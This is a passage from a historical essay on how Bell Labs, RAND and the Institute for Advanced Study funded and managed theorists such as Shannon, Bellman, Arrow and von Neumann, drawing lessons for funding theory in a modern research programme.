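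Bell Labs' researchers worked under a good deal of management, which popular accounts tend to leave out. Pierce described Kelly as forceful and hot-tempered, and said he expected people to obey him on the direction of technical programmes. One of Kelly's colleagues said that the managers directly under him were people who could tolerate his personality and protect the staff below them. By contrast, Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at 'the idea factory'* (2025), which draws on a book by the journalist Jon Gertner, says that Kelly hired the best researchers he could find and then got out of their way.

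Pierce admired Kelly's plan but doubted it would work without leaders as good as Kelly. Under weak leaders, he wrote, research easily drifts from the organisation's purpose, and the rest of the organisation easily ignores it. Systems engineers can lose touch with both research and the telephone business. Managers meant to spare scientists from administration can start to care more about tidy budgets than about what the scientists need.

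### The mathematicians

The mathematics department was the part of Bell Labs most like a theory group. Thornton Fry, who had joined Western Electric as a mathematician in 1916, built it up and led it until 1944. In a 1941 survey of mathematics in industry, Fry described the industrial mathematician mainly as a consultant. Engineers brought him problems, and he helped them state the problems clearly and solve them. The mathematician's work was a service to the engineers, but they remained responsible for the project and its deadline.

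Hendrik Bode, who succeeded Fry, had shown how an engineer's question could lead to general theory. A long-distance telephone line needed many amplifiers, and each one added some distortion. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that feeding part of an amplifier's output back into its input greatly reduced the distortion. But a badly designed feedback amplifier could oscillate and become useless. Bode worked out how an amplifier's gain at different frequencies limits the delays it introduces, and so how much feedback a designer could safely use. Engineers could then tell that a design was impossible before they built it. His 1945 book on the subject became a standard text far outside the telephone business.

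The mathematicians were still doing both kinds of work in the 1970s. McKay told the California Public Utilities Commission that systems engineers used the results of mathematical research in their direct work for the operating companies. Bode's department was less closely tied to its host than Bethe's division was at Los Alamos. Looser ties leave more time for research, but they depend on engineers recognising when they need a mathematician.

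### Claude Shannon's theory of communication

Shannon joined the mathematics department in 1941, at 25, and had already begun the work that made him famous. In February 1939, as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote to Vannevar Bush that he had been studying, "off and on," the general properties of systems for sending messages, from the telegraph to television.

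During the war Shannon's managers gave him military problems. One was how to aim an anti-aircraft gun at where an aeroplane would be when the shell arrived, using tracking measurements that contained random errors. Shannon, Bode and another colleague, Ralph Blackman, wrote a report that compared this problem to separating a signal from noise on a communication line. Shannon also helped check the security of a secret telephone system that linked Washington and London from 1943, and in 1945 he wrote a classified report on the mathematics of ciphers.

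Ciphers were close to Shannon's own subject, communication. Code-breakers succeed because language is redundant, meaning that some letters and combinations of letters are much more likely than others. If a cipher simply swaps each letter for another, about 30 letters of English are nearly always enough to determine the solution. The same redundancy lets a reader correct a misprint and lets an engineer shorten a message without losing any of its content. Shannon told the historian David Kahn that he had worked on ciphers and communication together from about 1941, and that the two were too close to separate.

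In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he defined the average information in each symbol from a source as

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible symbols, and each symbol is independent of the ones before. The unit is the bit. A toss of a fair coin gives one bit. If a coin comes up heads 90% of the time, a toss gives only 0.47 bits on average, because the result is usually the expected one. A good enough code can therefore record 1,000 tosses of this coin in about 470 binary digits.

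Shannon then proved that a noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender wants and above which no code can. For a common kind of noise, the capacity is W log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where W is the range of frequencies the channel carries, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers could now tell how far a system was from the best possible one. But the proof gave no method for building a practical code, and engineers did not come close to the limit until the 1990s.

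Nobody at Bell Labs appears to have assigned Shannon this theory. His managers asked for the gunnery and cipher studies, and after the war they left him largely free to choose his own problems. He published the theory in the company's technical journal more than nine years after his letter to Bush. A sponsor who approved each project would have had trouble approving a proposal with no delivery date or product.

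The laboratories' contribution is harder to judge. Shannon had begun before he arrived, and without the war he might have finished sooner. But his assignments repeatedly involved problems about signals and noise, and he built on earlier work by the company's engineers. One of them, Ralph Hartley, had proposed in 1928 that information be measured by the number of different messages a sender could choose from. Shannon's measure also accounted for some messages being more likely than others.

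### Annual reviews and the limits of freedom

Bell Labs judged its researchers every year, although it did not make them write long research proposals. In Noll's account, each researcher gave his department head a list of the year's technical memoranda, papers, talks and patents. The department heads in a division then met and tried to rank all their technical staff in a single list, often after much argument, and their director made the final decision. Managers divided the ranking into eight bands and compared it with a similar list of salaries, which took age or experience into account. Someone who ranked high on merit but low on pay got a large raise that closed part of the gap.

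The managers judged people, not proposals, and most had done research themselves. Heads of research departments were supposed to keep doing research. Noll admits that department heads favoured their own people and that quarrels between them could affect the ranking. A theorist who spent several years on one idea would have had little to put on an annual list, and would have needed a department head who understood the idea and would argue for it.

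Managers could transfer a researcher whose results were poor or change his assignment, and they stopped lines of research that seemed to be going nowhere, including one on intelligence in pigeons. William Baker, the vice-president for research from 1955 to 1973, was upset when people said that his researchers had been free to do anything. He told Noll that managers chose the areas of research and directed the work in a way that led researchers to believe they had much freedom. Some of this control came through hiring, because Bell Labs recruited people whose dissertations already matched its interests.

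The managers interpreted relevance generously. Physics Today reported research in astrophysics, psychology and economics, and some theorists worked on high-energy physics even though the laboratories did no high-energy experiments. When someone at AT&T objected to research on computer music and art, Pierce and Baker defended it. But Noll got into trouble in the 1970s, when AT&T was fighting the second antitrust suit. He made a rough calculation suggesting that households were subsidising telephone service for businesses, and by his account Bell Labs told him to leave as a punishment. He moved to a job at AT&T. A theory group inside a government programme could run into the same problem if its results embarrassed the sponsor.

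Bell Labs also hired from a narrower group of people than its reputation suggests. Noll recalls that nearly all the professional staff in the 1960s were men. Most of the few women in research had no doctorate, and colleagues treated them as second-class citizens. He thinks there were so few women mainly because few studied science or engineering, though Bell Labs also expected women to be secretaries and typists. Baker said that before about 1955 Bell Labs had been notorious for not hiring scientists from abroad, and that AT&T's management objected when he started hiring them.

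The evidence about Jewish scientists is less clear. A fellow student told Noll he would not apply to Bell Labs because it did not hire Jews. When Noll arrived in the early 1960s, he found a number of Jewish colleagues, some in senior management, and guessed that the student's belief came from a policy Bell Labs had since dropped. If few people can do conceptual work, exclusions like these hurt even an employer who cares only about results.

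### What the antitrust suits did to the money

In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. A consent decree settled the case in January 1956 and let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents without charge and its new ones at reasonable rates, and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications. Cleo Craig, AT&T's president, called the terms "severe" in a statement printed by Broadcasting Telecasting, but he was pleased that manufacturing, research and telephone service would stay together.

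The decree limited what AT&T could earn from a discovery like the transistor, which turned out to have major uses outside telephones. But licence fees, not patent income, paid for the research, so the decree probably did little harm to the researchers' budget. In the 1970s AT&T used its share of patent royalties only to reduce the licence fee slightly.

The November 1974 suit did more damage. The government accused AT&T of using its monopoly to hold back competitors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (1984), the government wanted a break-up partly so that revenue from monopoly services could not subsidise advanced ones. Basic research depended on a similar transfer of money. Earlier in 1974, Baker had told a Senate committee that breaking up the Bell System would "destroy Bell Laboratories".

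On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its operating companies and the licence fees they had paid it. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance network and most of Bell Labs. The operating companies, now in seven regional groups, jointly owned a new research organisation, Bellcore. *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, an article from around that time, reports that more than 25,000 people had worked for Bell Labs in 1982. About 4,000 of them moved to a new AT&T subsidiary, and another 3,000 were due to join what became Bellcore.

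Baker's prediction did not come true at once. Noll studied the effects for the National Science Foundation a few years later. He combined the figures for the separate organisations and found that research and development had kept its money and staff. These totals do not show whether the work became more short-term, and he warned at the time that the future was uncertain. In 1996 AT&T split again. The Bell Labs name and most of the laboratories went to Lucent, a new company built around the old Western Electric, and Noll writes that Lucent could not afford fundamental research on the old scale.

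### How much depended on the monopoly

Pierce thought the monopoly had mattered a great deal. In a 1986 essay that Noll quotes, Pierce wrote that making equipment brings in a far less stable income than providing an essential service. He also thought the laboratories had lost the clear national mission that had guided their research. A company with most of the country's telephones could use an improvement almost anywhere in the network, even if it took 20 years to arrive. A small competitor would have had to share the benefits with rivals who had paid nothing. Morris Tanenbaum, another Bell System witness, told the California Public Utilities Commission that no operating company was likely to pay for such research alone.

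Most of the people who defended the old system had worked for it, and some of them were fighting a lawsuit. Their own evidence also suggests that a monopoly wasn't enough to produce Bell's results. Hannay told Physics Today that governments ran most foreign telephone systems, and that those systems were inferior to Bell's. If so, many countries had a telephone monopoly without doing as well. He credited Bell's success to having research, manufacturing and service in one company. Even at AT&T, funding was not automatic. Pierce records that Kelly twice offered his resignation to AT&T's president because important work was short of funds, and got the funds both times.

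Protection from competition also had drawbacks. Noll thinks that it made Western Electric large and inefficient, and that Bell Labs came to believe it knew what customers wanted. Bell Labs spent more than $500 million developing the Picturephone, a video telephone that hardly anyone bought. The Picturephone was a development project, whereas research took a tiny share of the budget. That may have helped the researchers, since a sponsor can more easily tolerate long delays in work that costs 0.3% of its revenue.

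The break-up removed the licence fee and the old mission and divided the staff all at once, so it does not show how much of the protection came from the monopoly. The monopoly probably mattered to the researchers because it gave them a steady income that did not depend on their latest results, and other sponsors can provide that. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, an exchange of letters, describes groups of microchip companies that jointly pay for research useful to all of them and share the results without royalties. A government could set aside a fixed percentage of an alignment programme's budget for theory, or fund theorists steadily through a single broad contract, as the US Air Force did for RAND's mathematicians. Either way, the theorists would still need someone like Kelly to defend their share, because a legislature can change a percentage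 more easily than a telephone company can lose its customers.

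## Letting theorists choose problems under a military contract: mathematics at early RAND

The US Air Force paid RAND for a continuing programme of research instead of approving each study separately. Like Bell's licence fee, this gave theorists a steady income. But the money came from a single military customer that could end the contract, and some of the mathematics it funded had no obvious connection with aircraft.

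### The contract

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on air power after the war. In *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, Hounshell (1997) traces the plan to an October 1945 meeting between Arnold, an adviser from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three men from the Douglas Aircraft Company. One of the three, the engineer Frank Collbohm, later ran RAND for two decades. Project RAND began that December under a contract with Douglas, and by March 1946 it was a separate division of the company.

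Within two years RAND had more than 200 professionals, and Douglas's managers feared that housing the Air Force's advisers looked like a conflict of interest and would lose the company aircraft orders from the Air Force. The researchers were also uncomfortable in a company built around products. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, with an interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation, which also guaranteed its credit with commercial lenders. The Air Force transferred the contract from Douglas to the new corporation on 1 November.

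RAND's 1946 statement of work came from General Curtis LeMay's office. It covered "the broad subject of air warfare", on which RAND was to recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities". The terms were so loose that researchers could justify almost any topic that might one day help plan an air war.

RAND's anniversary volume, *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), lists the principles behind the contract. RAND would advise on nearly everything the Air Force did, with special attention to the long term. Its analysts would have ready access to decision-makers but stay clear of the service's doctrine and lobbying. RAND would choose its own subjects "as much as possible". *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, in Invention & Technology, reports that it could turn down Air Force requests that did not suit its staff.

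Collbohm enforced these principles. Ed Barlow, who joined RAND in 1948, recalled that Collbohm believed the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, when to deliver a result or what the answer should be (reprinted in Digby, *Early RAND*, 2001). Collbohm gave his researchers similar freedom. Their work had to pass critical internal reviews, but managers did not press them for particular conclusions. Another former staff member recalled in the same collection that Collbohm plainly disliked his study of foreign aid but never interfered with its publication.

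In return, Collbohm wanted the Air Force to be RAND's only client. He turned away from the Army, the Navy and the Department of Defense so that the Air Force could trust RAND to serve its mission alone, and staff understood that they should not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. Los Alamos scientists had similarly accepted strict secrecy outside the laboratory in exchange for free discussion inside it. RAND's mathematicians gave up less, because they could publish most of their work in ordinary journals.

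RAND had access to the top of the Air Force. Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, was RAND's chairman for much of the 1960s. In an interview published by the Columbia University Libraries Oral History Research Office (2006), he said that without relationships at that level, RAND could not have got anyone to consider or carry out its advice. Senior officers met the board from time to time, and some of the Air Force's most promising younger officers lived in Santa Monica and worked on RAND's studies.

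### Why a study of air war needed mathematicians

RAND's early leaders hoped to create a general science of warfare. During the Second World War, mathematicians in Britain and the United States had improved bombing and other operations by studying them statistically, a practice called operations research. Their methods worked on small problems in which conditions stayed fixed. In 1947 John Williams, who became the head of RAND's mathematicians, argued that these successes justified studying all of war the same way. That would require new mathematics for decisions made in sequence, against an opponent or with uncertain information.

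Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson had all worked for the Applied Mathematics Panel, a wartime government office, before they joined a section at RAND meant to measure "military worth", or how much a weapon or plan contributes to winning. In December 1946 Williams and Helmer met several consultants to decide what the section should do. The Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to hard data, such as the number of weapons and their physical effects, because results became less reliable the further the analysis moved from such data. Helmer wanted to study behaviour and develop methods for deciding under uncertainty. The group chose something closer to Helmer's plan. Theorists and their advisers, not officers, made this choice, which Hounshell thinks led to some of RAND's best work.

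Disagreements soon split the section into departments of mathematics, economics and social science. In the first half of 1949, Williams's mathematics department received 12% of RAND's research budget, about as much as aircraft (13%) and less than half as much as missiles (29%). A staff of 200 divided in the same proportions would have included about 24 mathematicians. This estimate is rough because some departments spent much of their money on outside contractors.

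Many theorists first came to RAND for a summer. Richard Bellman, a young mathematician at Stanford University, consulted there in the summers of 1948 and 1949 and gave up a tenured post to join in September 1952. The economist Kenneth Arrow came in 1948 and 1949 and never needed to leave academia. RAND also kept von Neumann on a retainer. Summer visits let RAND see how people worked before offering them jobs, and visitors took RAND's problems back to their universities. RAND's departments followed academic disciplines, which made it easier to move between RAND and universities.

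RAND had more freedom in choosing its problems than in choosing its people, because everyone needed a security clearance, including theorists whose work was not secret. In a 2004 acceptance speech, published on the American Automatic Control Council's page *Richard E. Bellman Control Heritage Award*, the mathematician Harold Kushner, who had known Richard Bellman at RAND, said that Bellman lost his clearance for a while after an anonymous tip that his brother-in-law was a communist. Bellman had not seen the man since he was about 13. Some colleagues shunned Bellman while he was trying to get the clearance back, though Hounshell notes that another possible reason was that Bellman had given the FBI the names of communists he had known at Princeton.

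Williams wanted his mathematicians to talk to engineers and economists. He planned the building that RAND moved into in 1953, with offices around courtyards so that people from different fields would keep running into each other. RAND's best-known mathematical work had started before the building opened, so earlier contacts were probably more important than the layout, though popular accounts give the layout a lot of credit. For example, Bellman asked Paxson in 1949 what RAND was interested in, and Paxson's answer gave Bellman his main subject.

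Some departments benefited less from this contact than others. *Organizing Complexity*, a history of collaboration at RAND, describes a wide gap between the social scientists, who used qualitative methods, and most of their colleagues, who preferred numbers and derided the social sciences as unscientific.

The mathematicians also had their own computer. Williams and others concluded in 1949 that they could not buy the machine they wanted, so RAND built one to von Neumann's design and named it the Johnniac after him. It began working in 1953.

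### Game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published its founding book in 1944, and the military worth section thought the theory ideal for planning wars. Its best-developed part dealt with two-player games in which one player gains exactly what the other loses.

Suppose an attacker can bomb one of two targets, worth 3 and 1, and the defender can protect only one. Bombing destroys a target unless it is protected. If the defender always protects the more valuable target, the attacker will bomb the other, so the defender has to be unpredictable. The best plan is to protect the valuable target three-quarters of the time. The attacker then expects to destroy the same value by bombing either target, since 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾ = ¾. Surprisingly, the attacker's best plan is to bomb the less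 valuable target three-quarters of the time.

Hounshell calls RAND the leading centre for game theory between 1946 and 1962. Lloyd Shapley, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood worked on it there. John Nash came as a consultant in 1950, but he had already done his most famous work as a student at Princeton, where he proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. That same year, Flood and Dresher devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both betray than if neither does. Two countries in an arms race may face this kind of problem, which a theory of pure conflict cannot describe.

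RAND's researchers took up game theory on their own initiative, and it was not much help to the Air Force. They could not find workable mathematics for real conflicts, which can involve several players who learn, share some interests and behave irrationally. Charles Hitch, the head of the economics department, called game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. RAND nevertheless kept Shapley on until 1981, for more than a quarter of a century in all, according to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. He shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics. A sponsor that insisted on military results would have had good reason to stop this work in the 1950s.

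### Linear and dynamic programming

Linear programming came closest to answering an Air Force request. It finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits can be written as simple sums. For example, it can work out how to move the most cargo with a fixed number of aircraft, crews and flying hours. The possible plans form a shape with flat sides, and if there is a best plan, at least one is at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there is none.

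Dantzig developed the method in the late 1940s, when he was a mathematical adviser to the Air Force and a consultant to RAND, and joined RAND full-time in the early 1950s. "Programming" was a military word for scheduling, which the Air Force already had to do, so it could see what the mathematics was for. In 1955 two RAND programmers, William Orchard-Hays and Leola Cutler, wrote linear programming software for the Johnniac. RAND's economists used the method to study logistics and compare weapons, and it became a standard tool of operations research.

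Bellman's work on dynamic programming was less closely tied to a request when it began. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) collects his account of it from his autobiography. Since he was sixteen, Bellman had wanted to work on number theory, a branch of pure mathematics. Paxson suggested that he look at "multistage decision processes", in which each decision changes the situation for the next one.

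Bellman's central idea was that whatever somebody has done so far, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation they are now in. In its simplest form, this gives the equation

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Vₙ₋₁(s′)].

Here Vₙ(s) is the most that anyone can gain from situation s with n decisions left, r(s, a) is the immediate gain from choice a, and s′ is the situation that follows. The equation lets us start with the last decision and work backwards.

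Working backwards can greatly reduce the number of calculations. If an aircraft has to cross ten lines, each with five possible crossing points, and can fly from any point on one line to any point on the next, it has 5¹⁰ possible routes, or nearly ten million. A planner working backwards finds the best way to finish from each of the five points on the ninth line, then from each point on the eighth, and so on. This takes 25 additions for each of nine lines and five more for the starting point, or 230 in all. The planner also learns what to do if the aircraft strays from its route. Bellman called a rule that covers every situation a policy.

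Bellman took several years to see what his idea could do. In the summer of 1951 he and two visiting mathematicians tried hard to solve the general case of an equation from a study of repeated strikes, but failed. That summer he also did some number theory with one of the visitors, Harold Shapiro, because they happened to be in the same place. He later wrote that he should have seen "several years before" that his method applied to control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. He didn't start seriously calculating numerical answers until about 1954, partly because computers were improving. Reviewers looking at the work after two or three years would have found interesting equations but few usable numbers.

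The Air Force had not asked for dynamic programming, but RAND's economists later used it alongside Dantzig's method, and it spread through control engineering and operations research. Several people had used similar ideas before Bellman. Rufus Isaacs, also at RAND, found a similar principle for games of pursuit and described it in three internal reports. In a 1966 talk in Moscow, he implied that Bellman had taken the idea from him. In another speech on AACC's page, a friend of both men recalls that Bellman was close to tears, and that Isaacs then spent much of his time trying to prove that he had been first. Internal reports made it easy to share unfinished ideas but did not settle who deserved the credit.

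### Did Bellman have to hide his mathematics?

Bellman wrote that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 because he felt he had to hide from the Air Force and Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, that he was really doing mathematics at RAND. By his account, Wilson hated the word "research" and turned red when he heard it. Bellman chose "programming" because it sounded practical and "dynamic" because nobody could use it as an insult. He thought even a member of Congress could not object to the result.

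Wilson cannot have been the official who made Bellman choose the name "dynamic programming", because he became Secretary of Defense in January 1953, more than two years after the autumn in the story. *On the theory of dynamic programming* (Bellman, 1952) appeared in the journal of the National Academy of Sciences before he took office.

Kushner remembered two other explanations. In one, which is possible, the hostile official was an Assistant Secretary of the Air Force who was about to visit RAND. But when Kushner asked him, Bellman said he was trying to outdo Dantzig by replacing "linear" with "dynamic". Kushner thought Bellman might have had both motives. Bellman may have invented the Wilson story or attached a later official to an earlier worry.

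In a 2006 speech on AACC's page, the control theorist Tamer Başar drew on the story to advise researchers to keep doing what they think is right but be flexible about how they promote it. That may be good advice, but the broad contract and Collbohm's refusal to let the Air Force choose topics probably protected Bellman much more than the name did. Disguising the work is a poor explanation of why RAND could do mathematics, since Bellman's 1952 title contained the word "theory" and Williams openly ran a mathematics department with a substantial budget.

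### Kenneth Arrow and social choice

Arrow was looking for a dissertation topic when he came to RAND in the summer of 1948 to think about applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The theory requires a utility function for each player, which gives a number to how much the player values each outcome. Helmer, a philosopher by training, told Arrow he could not see in what sense a country had a utility function. Arrow replied that an economist had already dealt with the problem, and Helmer asked him to write an explanation.

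The problem turned out to be much harder than Arrow had expected. Suppose three equally large groups of citizens rank three policies. The first group prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two-thirds of the citizens then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent order. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person always gets their way.

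Arrow finished the work as a RAND memorandum in July 1949. It became his dissertation and, in 1951, the book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. The committee that awarded him the Nobel prize singled it out. The Air Force had not asked for it and had no obvious use for it. If anything, it cast doubt on treating a country as one player with consistent preferences, as RAND's military games did. Helmer could raise the problem because nobody expected Arrow to deliver a finished model of the Soviet Union by the end of the summer.

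### How far the sponsor shaped the theory

Since the 1980s historians have debated whether military money distorted American science. Paul Forman argued in 1985 that it had changed the content of physics as well as its institutions. Critics, including Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger, replied that nobody had shown how science would otherwise have developed, and that military money may simply have added to what scientists were already doing.

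Hounshell thinks the Cold War shaped RAND's research throughout. RAND's staff saw the Soviet Union as an enemy that could destroy their country, and this affected which problems they chose and how they approached them. Game theorists had a good model for two enemies in a single nuclear exchange, and it matched the war the Air Force was preparing for. Nathan Leites, a political scientist at RAND, wrote a book that tried to deduce the Soviet leaders' rules of conduct from the works of Lenin and Stalin. Hounshell found that former colleagues still praised the book for inspiring them. These biases were harder to see once RAND's methods and people had moved to universities and government.

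RAND's defenders point to studies that annoyed the Air Force. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, gives an example in the anniversary volume. In 1951 officers asked where to put new overseas bases for bombers they expected to use in a first strike. A team led by Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician, asked instead whether the bombers could survive a Soviet attack and still strike back. It recommended keeping more of them in the United States, which was unpopular but had a large effect on American policy. Builder also admits that people with radical ideas often had to fight their own specialist colleagues and "a nervous management" before reaching the Air Force.

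The defenders show that RAND could disagree with the Air Force about how to fight or deter a war. Cases in which RAND questioned the Air Force's purpose are harder to find. Barlow discovered one limit in 1960, when he told Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something more constructive. Collbohm said he could, but that there would be no money to pay him.

The critics' case is weaker for mathematics than for strategy. The sponsor's interests affected which theorems people looked for, and Bellman might have stayed with number theory if he had never visited RAND. But Air Force funding did not make a proof less valid, and people with no interest in air war could use Arrow's theorem or the simplex method. The danger was greater when analysts had to decide what to maximise. Paxson led a study of bombing the Soviet Union that compared more than 400,000 combinations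 of bombers and bombs to find the most damage per dollar. It recommended large numbers of cheap, old-fashioned bombers and ignored how little bomb material the United States had. Air Force pilots hated the study, and RAND's staff had to rethink their methods.

After a second large study failed in 1951, RAND gave up on a general theory of air warfare, the goal that had justified hiring mathematicians. It had pursued that goal for about five years. The mathematics department survived because its methods were useful for smaller problems and because the contract did not require RAND to achieve the original goal.

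### How the Air Force's trust wore out

RAND's freedom depended on the Air Force needing its advice. During the 1950s the Air Force built up its own research staff and chose another company to manage long-range missile development. Relations became much worse after 1961, when Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, hired Hitch and others from RAND. They brought budgeting methods that RAND had developed for the Air Force, which had rejected them. McNamara's office also paid for more and more RAND research, which often contradicted the Air Force. Collbohm had wanted a single client to avoid this kind of conflict.

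In 1962, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein in RAND because Congress was pressing him to spend less on consultants. Collbohm told Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it immediately. Golden reported that he accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head". The threat worked because the Air Force still relied on RAND, but it probably strained the relationship. According to Hounshell, the Air Force then committed itself to doing much of its own analysis.

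Stanton wanted RAND to have enough in the bank to run for a year without government funding, because he thought a group of very bright people would sooner or later offend the military or Congress. In his Columbia University oral history interview, he recalled pleading with the Pentagon for a little extra on each job, which RAND could save for research the Air Force did not care for. He could not remember the Air Force forbidding any study RAND had proposed, but RAND normally discussed its ideas with the Air Force first, and he wanted to be able to start some without doing so.

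Stanton mentions that Harold Brown was then Secretary of the Air Force, a post Brown took up in October 1965. If Stanton remembered correctly, he was asking for this money about 17 years after RAND became independent, when the Air Force had less reason to be generous than it had in 1948.

In 1966 RAND decided to look for work outside defence. Time reported that year that Collbohm, who had kept 95% of RAND's effort on military research, was retiring. His successor, Henry Rowen, was a former RAND economist who had gone to work for the government and wanted RAND to do more on public policy. More clients made RAND less dependent on the Air Force but did not necessarily give theorists more freedom. RAND's physicists had gained a second sponsor in the 1950s, when the Atomic Energy Commission became their main source of money, but the commission's security rules cut them off from the rest of RAND.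 A client who wants a study of housing or hospitals also has little reason to pay for theorems that may take five years to become useful.

RAND lost the mathematicians gradually. Williams died in 1964, and Bellman moved to the University of Southern California in 1965, though there is no clear evidence that the quarrel with the Air Force drove him out. Shapley stayed for another 16 years. RAND has continued to grow, with revenue of more than $350 million in 2022, but Bunk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* reports that its programmes of fundamental research in science and technology have mostly stopped.

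## Keeping theorists outside and calling them in: the Institute for Advanced Study

RAND's mathematicians all depended on one contract, which the Air Force could have ended. A theorist with a permanent post at an endowed institute does not face that risk, and the government can still hire him for a few weeks or a single problem. Several professors at the Institute for Advanced Study worked for the military in this way, though its founders had not planned this.

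### Flexner's institute

Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld originally wanted to endow a medical school in or near Newark. In December 1929 two of their advisers took the idea to Abraham Flexner, who had inspected every medical school in the United States and Canada for a 1910 report. According to Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study*, which the Institute commissioned, Flexner talked them out of it by pointing out that Newark had neither the university nor the hospital that a good medical school needed. He was writing a book about universities, and suggested that the money go to the kind he described in it. After some months of negotiation, the plan became an institute for people who already had doctorates.

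Flexner (1939) argued in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* that most discoveries that turn out to be useful come from people following their curiosity. Guglielmo Marconi got the credit for radio, for example, but Flexner thought that James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz had done the essential work on electromagnetic waves without any use in mind. He also called for abolishing the word "use", and accepted that this would free "some harmless cranks" and waste some money. His examples are all successes, so they don't show what share of such research pays off. They do support the weaker claim that a sponsor who insists on a use in advance will miss some important work.

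Flexner offered one potential recruit "no duties—only opportunities", according to Public Discourse (2017). Professors would have no students to supervise, no committees and no faculty meetings. Nobody set them tasks, and their appointments normally ran until they were 65. But by 1944 the professors were holding faculty meetings, where they discussed their pensions, among other things.

The pensions caused trouble because the endowment was smaller than Flexner had expected. The founders' advisers had talked of $30 million, but The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute* (1957) put the endowment at about $18 million. The Institute concentrated on mathematics and history, partly because a small staff could be outstanding in those fields. In 1943 the trustees set a firm retirement age of 65, although Flexner had told two older scholars that they might stay longer to finish their life's work. Both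 protested, but neither got an extension. Albert Einstein and the mathematician Oswald Veblen also objected, and Bamberger directed that they keep their full salaries. The Institute's professors had no sponsor to satisfy, but the terms of their posts still depended partly on Bamberger's goodwill.

### Von Neumann's other employers

John von Neumann became a professor at the Institute in 1933, when he was 29. His post had no particular duties, so he was free to advise other people. Veblen had set an example by working on and off since 1918 for Aberdeen Proving Ground, where the Army tested guns, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An early history of computing at Princeton*.

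In the early 1940s von Neumann became interested in the flow of fluids, whose equations most mathematicians considered hopeless. An explosion is also a problem in fluid flow, because the shock wave travels through air, water or metal that moves as it passes. This made him valuable to almost everyone who designed weapons. His main military clients were these:

| Client | Years | What he did for it |
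|---|---|---|
| Army laboratory at Aberdeen | 1940–57 | Advised on ballistics, shock waves and computing |
| Navy Bureau of Ordnance | 1941–55 | Studied blast waves and explosive charges |
| Los Alamos | 1943–55 | Worked on implosion and later on the hydrogen bomb |
| RAND | from about 1948 | Advised on game theory and computing |
| Air Force | 1951–57 | Sat on its scientific board and chaired a committee on long-range missiles |
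| Atomic Energy Commission | 1952–57 | Advised it, then served as a commissioner from 1955 |

Von Neumann's outside jobs demanded very different amounts of his time. John Williams of RAND offered him $200 a month and joked that RAND wanted only the ideas that came to him while he was shaving. His post on the Atomic Energy Commission was full-time, and he took leave from the Institute to do it.

Von Neumann's most important service was probably carrying methods from one client to another. Invention & Technology's *How Von Neumann Showed The Way* describes the best example. His implosion work at Los Alamos had depended on slow punched-card machines, so he already knew how useful a fast computer would be when he met Herman Goldstine, an Army mathematician, while waiting for a train in August 1944. Goldstine told him about ENIAC, an electronic computer the Army was paying the University of Pennsylvania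 to build, which would do 333 multiplications a second.

Von Neumann joined the ENIAC group as a consultant. Its engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, already knew that the machine's main weakness was the work of switching problems, which meant moving cables and could take two days or more. They were planning a successor that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers. Von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine and described it in a 101-page draft, which he finished at Los Alamos in June 1945. Later that year Los Alamos gave ENIAC its first large problem, a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Both projects were secret, and von Neumann was one of very few people in a position to connect them.

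He did something similar for the Air Force's planners. In October 1947 George Dantzig visited the Institute to ask about linear programming, the scheduling method he was developing. Von Neumann guessed that it was mathematically equivalent to the two-player games he had studied with Oskar Morgenstern, and on the spot he sketched the theory now called duality. It pairs every linear programme with a second one that has the same best value. If the first problem is how to move the most cargo with limited aircraft and crews, the second is to find what an extra aircraft or crew would be worth.

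This way of spreading ideas was unfair to some of the people who had them. Goldstine circulated the 1945 draft with only von Neumann's name on it, although in January 1944 Eckert had described a memory that would hold both instructions and numbers. Von Neumann later declined to share the credit. Eckert and Mauchly could not easily publish their work because it was secret, and for decades many people believed that von Neumann had invented the stored-program computer alone.

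### The Electronic Computer Project

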